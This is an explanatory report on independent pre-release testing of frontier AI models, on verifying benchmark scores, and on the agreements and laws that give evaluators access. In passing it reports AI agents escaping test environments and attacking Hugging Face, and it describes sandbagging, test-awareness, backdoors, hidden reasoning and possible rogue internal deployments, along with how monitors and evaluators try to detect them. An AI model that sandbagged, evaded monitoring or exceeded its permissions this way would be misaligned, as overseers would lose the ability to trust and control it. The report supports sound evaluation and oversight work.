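# Independent Testing of AI Models Before Release and Independent Checking of Benchmark Scores

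## Who tests AI models besides their developers

Third-party evaluation is the testing of an AI model by a body that neither built nor sells it. Governments, non-profits and a few companies do this work, and most of them began in 2022 or 2023. They concentrate on large general-purpose models from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some tests are pre-deployment evaluations, run before the developer releases the model to the public or to its first customers. Others are run after release, when anyone with an account can repeat them.

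Developers also test their own models, and their results are usually the first anyone sees. With a major new model, a developer normally publishes a system card, a long document that reports the tests it ran. The card includes scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare models. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard for non-specialists even with a search engine. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub and checks whether its fixes work.

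The rest of a system card is mostly about risk. It covers whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It also covers how easily a user can get around the model's safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitors meant to stop it from helping with harm. Benchmark scores help to sell a model, while risk tests inform the decision whether to release it and with which safeguards.

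### Why a second measurement

The developer chooses the tests, the settings and what goes into the card, and it benefits from a good result. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, warns that small changes in the prompt or settings sometimes change a score considerably, and that testers often do not report which prompt they used. A developer can try several reasonable set-ups and publish the best score without lying, but its customers may never see that level of performance.

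In risk tests, the temptation is to get a low score rather than a high one, and a tester can do so by making little effort to draw out the model's best performance. This effort is called elicitation, and when it is weak, a dangerous model can look harmless.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made an early case for outside tests in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote after about a year of work. It argued that an evaluator without a conflict of interest brings legitimacy, including in the choice of which risks to examine. It also expected outside testers to find attacks that the developer had missed and could then defend against. And a state body can build its knowledge of national security threats into its tests. AISI was arguing for its own usefulness, but this last point seems hard to dispute, because a company cannot design a test around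 intelligence it has never seen.

AISI described an evaluation as a snapshot and thought the science of evaluation was too immature for outside testers to certify a system as safe.

An outside result can also be less accurate than the developer's own. An evaluator with a few days may miss an ability that the developer found over months of work. The AI Security Institute acknowledges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it may generally underestimate the ceiling of what models can do. When two measurements disagree, the independent one is not necessarily right, and somebody has to find out why they differ.

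### Two different jobs

"Independent evaluation" is a loose term for two jobs that differ in almost every practical respect.

Pre-deployment evaluation deals mainly with dangerous abilities and safeguards, and most of it happens in private. Evaluators need access to the unreleased model, which only the developer can give, normally under a voluntary agreement. Developers often also provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A version without refusal training, called a helpful-only model, lets evaluators measure what the model could do for someone who had got past the refusals.

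Little of this reaches the public. Until December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It still withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. That is a fair reason, since a good test of whether a model can help with a pathogen has to include much of what an attacker would need to know, but withholding the details also prevents outsiders from checking the test.

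Benchmark verification is open to more organizations than pre-release testing. An outside body runs a benchmark itself to check or replace the score that the developer reported. It usually does so after release, on the same model that customers use, so it needs little more than an account and the money to pay for the queries. Epoch AI runs each benchmark with consistent settings across models and publishes code very close to what it ran. For most of the benchmarks it runs, it also posts logs that show every exchange with the model and how each answer scored. Epoch reports only what it can run, so its results leave out models that developers keep in-house.

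For FrontierMath, however, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, Epoch shows the models' work on only ten public questions. Questions that circulate freely tend to end up in training data. This problem, called contamination, can raise a model's score without any gain in ability.

The two jobs overlap. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models after release, partly to have a baseline for judging new ones. It needs no special permission to test open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In 2026 AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on cyber tasks. It found that the two performed about as well as frontier models released four to seven months before them.

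Benchmark re-runs and pre-deployment evaluations add different information to a system card. A re-run gives readers a score they can compare with the developer's score on the same questions. A pre-deployment evaluation often has no developer score to compare with, because the evaluator wrote the tasks. It provides evidence on a question that the developer may have studied differently or not at all.

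### The evaluating bodies

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff, and reports funding of £66 million a year. Its researchers test models for skill in hacking, chemistry and biology, and for the ability to work autonomously or escape human control. They also try to break the models' safeguards and study AI's effects on society. AISI wrote Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, which Epoch AI and several national institutes use. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

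AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025 (UK government, *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, 2025), draws on two years of testing on more than 30 frontier systems. Unless the report notes otherwise, AISI ran each task ten times on each model. It found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, but of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much work to break as the other.

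*Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), also put the total at more than 30 models. That count is now a year old and must be too low. In 2026 AISI published, among other things, a cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from beginning to end. But a count of models does not show how thoroughly AISI examined each one. AISI wrote the *Trends Report* to describe the general direction of progress rather than to rank models or developers, so it is of little use for checking a particular system card.

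The American counterpart, which is part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and has since been renamed twice. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late October 2026, its NIST web page was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The second change was probably due to a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre's evaluations up to the summer of 2026 carry the acronym CAISI, which remains the most convenient name for it.

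CAISI leads the US government's unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and it also assesses foreign models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. AISI reports the number of systems instead, so the two totals don't show which body has done more. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

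The centre still does some of its work publicly. Later that month it asked for public comment on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a person gets from a model beyond what they could already do. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark from its partnership with the centre. Scale kept the questions private, and its head of policy said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely circulated ones.

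Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan. In May 2024, governments agreed to form an international network of AI safety institutes. By the end of 2025, it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run joint exercises, but the national institutes remain responsible for testing particular models.

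Outside government, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) does the work most similar to that of the institutes. This Californian non-profit started in 2022 as a team within another research organisation, became independent in 2023 and relies mainly on donations. It studies what AI agents can do without human help. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. AISI applied the same method to its own cyber tasks and found that the time horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

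Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023 with philanthropic money, specialises in testing AI models for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate.

Epoch AI, founded in 2022, publishes its own benchmark runs next to results from outside leaderboards. Grants and donations fund most of its benchmarking, and some is commissioned. Artificial Analysis, a company that has published comparisons since early 2024, runs a common set of benchmarks on new models and combines the scores into a single index. It also measures speed and price. Its income comes from subscriptions and commissioned research. The ARC Prize Foundation, which is supported by donors, grew out of a competition that the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched in 2024. It maintains the ARC-AGI benchmarks, whose puzzles are easy for most people but have been hard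 for AI models, and it verifies developers' scores on tasks it keeps private.

Gray Swan, which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University founded in 2024, tests AI safeguards publicly, but its work does not fit neatly into either pre-release testing or checking benchmark scores. It sells AI security products, so it does business in the industry it rates. By early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* held reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks, with the test items kept private. In its trials of attacks that sought help with chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan collects many of its attacks through open contests, which have paid out more than $1 million in prizes.

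### How much of a score is chance

If a developer reports 85% on GPQA Diamond and an outside body gets 82%, it helps to know how much chance alone can change a score before asking which score is right.

Think of the questions as a sample from a much larger pool that the authors could have written. The model answers a random question from that pool correctly with probability p. Each answer scores 1 or 0, and the variance of one such score is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured score:

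standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 85% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% interval is roughly the score plus or minus two standard errors, which here is 80% to 90%. A three-point gap is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. Small tests have larger errors. If a model tries each of 25 tasks once and completes about half, its score has a standard error of 10 points.

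The formula assumes that the results are independent, and often they are not. Gray Swan's contest figures include 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%. For that rate, the formula gives a standard error below a hundredth of a percentage point. That is far too small, because only 4,508 people made all the attempts, and anyone who finds a trick that works will presumably use it again.

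Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which averages out the randomness in a model's answers. But a model's score also depends on which 198 questions happen to be in the benchmark, and repeated runs don't average that out. Sixteen runs therefore reduce the uncertainty in a score much less than 16 times as many questions would.

Two testers who use the same questions share any luck in which questions were chosen, so that luck can't explain a large gap between their scores. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap. Epoch believes that the two testers used different settings, but it is hard to establish which difference mattered without details of the original prompt and temperature (the setting that controls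 how random a model's answers are).

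## Agreements and laws that give evaluators early access

In the United States and Britain, outside bodies test unreleased models by agreement with the developer, and no national law in either country requires developers to give them access. The European Union comes closer to requiring it, since companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using independent evaluators, with exceptions. California requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, and New York will do so from January 2027, but neither state requires developers to use them.

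Most formal agreements are between developers and governments. Non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research have no official powers and arrange access with each developer privately.

### American agreements and Executive Order 14409

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed the first American agreements, memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that promised it access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renegotiated the terms, and a spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that both partnerships continue under updated memoranda. NIST did not list the changes but attributed them to directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

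A memorandum of understanding is normally a statement of intentions rather than an enforceable contract. A company that stopped cooperating would probably have more to fear from bad relations with the government than from a lawsuit.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before and after release, as well as some joint research. They also allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other parts of government can take part. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives CAISI regular feedback.

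Less than a month later the White House opened a second route, for hacking ability only. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models reach it, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The order does not mention CAISI, and CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role.

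The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) put the deadline at 1 August. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early to strengthen their defences.

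The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before public release, although JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes them as running up to public release. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model unusually good at helping with pathogens but ordinary at hacking would not be covered, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to see it early.

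In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the design because the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. These centres do not depend on developers' money and already have secure facilities and technical staff. Liu admits that another assessor would add time and cost but thinks both are manageable. The added time may be harder to manage than the cost, since at most 30 days are available.

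CBS News reported in September 2026 that officials had finalised the framework in August but had not published it. The public therefore cannot tell how long the government usually gets with a model, or what happens if it finds something alarming and the developer disagrees.

It is also hard to tell how voluntary the arrangement is. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or a requirement for clearance before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it voluntary in form but stressed how much institutional machinery it builds, including a government-managed review window before release. Democratic Congressman Don Beyer worried instead that companies remained free to release powerful systems.

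In July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a decision the companies had previously made themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the partner lists for Anthropic's cybersecurity model Mythos and for a similar OpenAI programme now needed government approval. The White House still called participation voluntary. CNBC's report relied on two unnamed people, but if they were right, developers had reasons to cooperate that are not in the order.

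The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, introduces private auditors. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

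Auditing a company's controls differs from testing its model, because an auditor can confirm that staff followed the company's procedures without running the model. It is not yet clear whether these auditors will get access to unreleased models.

### Britain's 17 days without early access

British access began with a promise by leading developers, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, to let governments test their models before release. The next year, according to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee raised concerns about Politico reports that the new British institute could not get access to some of the models.

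By 2026 the government was much more confident. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs on 8 July that AISI had evaluated all the core recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He also said that no other country outside the United States could evaluate these companies' closed models before release.

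MPs at the same hearing were less reassured. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, pointed out that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, said that AISI had only interim results on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a shortened testing period. Narayan replied that AISI had run a fairly full set of evaluations and offered to share the details with the committee, but also called Britain's access "very tenuous".

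In September, Anthropic made a new model, Mythos 5.1, available to a set of American organisations but not to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, and a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

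The administration said it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before it let partners have the models. A senior official told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. This policy is hard to reconcile with Narayan's claim in July that Britain got its first look well before deployment. Both can be true only if earlier American reviews ended early enough to leave AISI some time before release.

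Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained much. Anthropic said in its Mythos 5.1 announcement that it was working with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners. Neither company had replied to an inquiry seeking confirmation when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported the story. In Stan's account, Anthropic apparently went along with the request, but OpenAI's response is unclear.

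Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models went on general sale, so AISI mainly lost the time to test them before launch and, presumably, access to any versions with reduced safeguards. AISI had no other way to test Mythos 5.1, because it was not on general sale.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. According to Butcher, the newspaper credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. American developers could once again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to the Reuters story *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), published in The Straits Times.

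Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, counting from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. It was probably longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico published. Most accounts describe a request, though Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing. Either way, the administration cut off an ally's access and restored it without a new law, and AISI had no legal means to object.

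### The British debate about a statutory duty

British ministers have declined to give AISI statutory powers but have not ruled them out. When an MP asked about such powers in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That answer is reasonable for a hiring tool or a medical device, but it does not cover a general-purpose model that nobody is using yet.

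A year later, Narayan told MPs that giving access a basis in law might at some point be a helpful improvement. Pressure grew over the summer as AI agents broke out of their test environments. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. AISI also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across 122 runs of its own tests that month, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

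On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack, and how confident the government was in developers' own pre-deployment tests (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate government action, although its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress rather than early access. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Politico published its story about the White House request the next day.

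In November, Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs called AISI's work invaluable and identified ten gaps in the British framework. One is the lack of statutory powers to get access to models. Another is the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment, which a right to test models would not include. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, the disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company reach different conclusions about safety.

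Later that month, on 29 November, AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages to MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They thought, though they were far from sure, that AI might outgrow people's means of supervising it if development continued on its current course. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

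The passages Burnham read out describe a danger and contain no request for new powers, but they are relevant to the argument about access. If companies use their newest models internally to build the next ones, some of the risk arises before release, and a test shortly before launch is too late to catch it.

Burnham responded with four principles, which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The one closest to third-party evaluation is independent verification, which would let outside experts check whether developers are managing risks effectively. Burnham suggested these experts might work inside the AI labs. A British law seems further off. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill.

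### Rules in the European Union, California and New York

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to evaluate those models and document adversarial testing. In adversarial testing, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The Act does not require providers to have outsiders do this work.

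The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still show in another way that it complies with the EU AI Act.

Signatories to the Code must assess a model's systemic risks before they put it on the market, and this assessment must include testing by qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. The Code allows two exceptions to the independent testing. One applies when the new model is at least about as safe, on the risk in question, as a model that has already gone through the full process. The other applies when the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 working days. In that second case, the company must treat the missing outside evidence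 as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Few evaluators are qualified, so the second exception could apply often. How much the Code adds will depend on how hard companies search for them and how closely the Commission checks. The Code still gives non-governmental evaluators a formal place in pre-release testing, which neither the American order nor the British arrangement does.

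Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also allowed the Commission, through its AI Office, to demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, and to appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power is for checking compliance or investigating a systemic risk, so the AI Office does not automatically receive every model before release. In July, before the power took effect, Narayan told MPs that, to the minister's knowledge, no country had pre-deployment access by statute. The European power only partly changes that.

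California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. With each new frontier model, they must also publicly report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use such evaluators, but a developer that uses none must disclose this, and customers and journalists could then question the decision.

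Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to the Californian law, and both rely on disclosure. Congress could weaken both laws. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

Supporters of voluntary access can point to its speed. CAISI renegotiated its agreements without waiting for Congress, and NIST says it drafted them to be flexible enough for a fast-changing technology. A statute would have to settle definitions in advance, such as whether a required test covers only the underlying model or also, as eWeek notes, an agent with tools, credentials and network access. As in the AI Act, a law can set the basic duty and leave the details to a code that officials can revise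 more easily. Voluntary access can also end quickly, as AISI found in September.

Narayan's argument in July was mainly about trust and competence. None of the companies concerned trains its models or is legally based in Britain, yet they give AISI access, and Narayan credited the expertise that the government had built up. Anyone who wants to replace a mechanism that works has to show that the new one would work better. Cavanaugh and Camilleri lend the argument some support. They observe that AISI's pre-deployment evaluations have found dozens of vulnerabilities, which gives developers a selfish reason to keep inviting it. But a company that values the tests should still value them under a statute. The law would make a difference mainly with companies that did not want to be tested, or no longer did.

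Candour seems to me the most persuasive reason for keeping access voluntary.

A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it can hardly force engineers to explain where they think the model is weak or to help when a test fails for a routine technical reason. A company forced by law to give access may let its lawyers decide what to share, and they would tend to share the minimum.

Dependence on goodwill can also make an evaluator less candid, because one that needs an invitation to test the next model has a reason to be gentle about the current one. There is no sign that AISI has held back, and it has reported weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. But outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had held back, because so much of its work is private.

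The argument for compulsory access is that a company could not withdraw it after a change of management, a quarrel or a bad result. In July, Maynard raised the worry with Narayan that Britain was relying on American goodwill and could not know what Trump would do the next day. The White House request became public eleven weeks later.

It is much less clear that a British statute would have helped. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so that condition would not have applied. If a model had been on sale in Britain, the developer would have faced conflicting demands from two governments and might have launched later in Britain. The committee itself notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction.

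A British legal duty to provide early access would therefore protect AISI better if a company changed its mind than if the White House did. An American statute would not have this weakness, since the main closed-model developers are American. However, Executive Order 14409 expressly avoids requiring clearance before release.

Open-weight models limit both approaches. Narayan told MPs that Britain has no statutory power over the increasingly capable models that Chinese developers release openly, and concluded that it has to strengthen its defences as well as test models. AISI can test these models once they are released, but by then anyone can download them.

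Compulsory and voluntary access can coexist. A law could guarantee evaluators a minimum, such as a set number of days with the model before release, and evaluators could negotiate for more. Developers would still have reasons to offer more than the minimum, and if they stopped, AISI would keep the access guaranteed by law.

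## How much of the model evaluators see, and for how long

Early access can mean a three-day login, or a desk in the developer's offices and interviews with its engineers, but most outside testers get neither. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users.

### From the finished product to the company's files

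The shallowest form of access is querying the product on sale, which is possible only after the model's release. It shows what customers can get from the model with its safeguards on, but not what the model is able to do. If the model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether it is able to. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on customers' queries can also leave too few attempts for a reliable score.

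Early access through an API, the interface by which software sends queries to a model, lets evaluators start testing sooner, but the model may still refuse their requests. To avoid refusals, evaluators need a helpful-only model, which is one that hasn't been trained to refuse, and the developer has to switch off the separate filters that screen prompts and answers. If a model solves 2% of a set of dangerous chemistry problems with its safeguards and 60% without them, it has the ability and the safeguards are suppressing it. If it solves 2% both times, it is probably bad at chemistry, and the evaluator has learned little about the safeguards.

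A helpful-only model that scores low could still be sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below its ability. The reasoning a model writes before it answers can help evaluators tell. METR and Apollo Research have used such reasoning in tests of OpenAI's models since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). In a test of GPT-5.5, Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might block its release or cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly at least 99.6% of the time on each task. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. The result may therefore be weaker evidence of how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test.

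Written reasoning is weaker evidence if the developer penalised suspicious thoughts during training, because the model may have learned to leave them out. An evaluator who sees only the text can't tell whether the developer did this. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging. OpenAI had told METR that it put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR also relied partly on an automated monitor, which had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier trial.

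Evaluators with fine-tuning access can train the model further on their own examples. This training may bring out an ability that prompting did not, so a model that still fails afterward gives better evidence that the ability is missing than one that fails under prompting alone. Fine-tuning access matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves.

Charnock and colleagues put log-probabilities, which give the model's probability for each possible next word or word fragment, at about the same depth of access. Without them, an evaluator has to estimate the chance of a correct answer from repeated attempts. When the answer is a single letter, log-probabilities let the evaluator read that chance directly, leaving only the error from the choice of questions. If the model reasons before it answers, the chance changes with the reasoning, so the evaluator still needs repeated attempts.

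Deeper access covers the activations, which are the numbers inside the model as it processes text, and the weights, which are the parameters that training produced. Evaluators can look for internal patterns associated with lying, or alter the activations to see whether a hidden ability appears. This helps with backdoors, where a secret trigger changes the model's behaviour, because an evaluator who can only send queries is unlikely to find the trigger. Charnock and colleagues report that such methods, used on open-weight models, have exposed harmful behaviour that ordinary querying missed. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted full access of this kind on a closed model.

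Evaluators also need access to a developer's documents and staff, because even the weights don't show how the developer uses its model. For example, whether an AI agent could do damage unnoticed inside the company depends on its permissions and on who watches the logs. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

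Evaluators can also check a company's argument without running a new test. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's follow-up questions, in writing and in interviews, helped Anthropic notice an internal miscommunication about training methods that might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that METR thought an internal survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had shared only some of the non-public evidence behind that section.

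Evaluators have to take much of what a company tells them on trust. OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's relevant abilities, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them, so its finding of low risk depends on them.

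The investigation of the Hugging Face attack went further but was brief. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

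### Two scales for describing access

Charnock and colleagues sort these arrangements into three access levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time.

At Access Level 1, evaluators query the model through an API. They can also use helpful-only variants and versions from different points in training, read the model's written reasoning, and switch filters on and off. The developer tells them the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), which dangerous topics training covered, and how well its safety filters perform, and gives them a summary of its own test results. Evaluators have at least 20 business days for testing. Charnock and colleagues think this level suits minor updates and models that pose little risk.

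Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model samples its answers, and the filters' response to each prompt. Evaluators also learn in detail how the developer ran its own tests. The minimum time stays the same. Charnock and colleagues intend this level for models with a significant jump in ability, and they think leading companies could offer it now.

At Access Level 3, evaluators get access to the model's activations, the filters themselves, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and the full reports and transcripts of internal tests. They have more than 20 business days. This level might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

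The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. They admit that the Code is open to interpretation, but if their reading is right, Level 1 is the minimum for companies that signed it.

More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for too little of another. An evaluator with the whole training set will still struggle to find a backdoor by querying alone, and an evaluator with only a week can't make much use of a large set of documents. Log-probabilities can save some time by reducing the number of attempts needed.

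Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), starting from the conclusion an outsider wants to draw. The levels describe audits of a whole company, in which independent experts use non-public information to check its claims about safety and security.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can inspect | What they still cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Model variants through an API, written reasoning, some documents, key staff | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
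| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff in several departments | Undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud |
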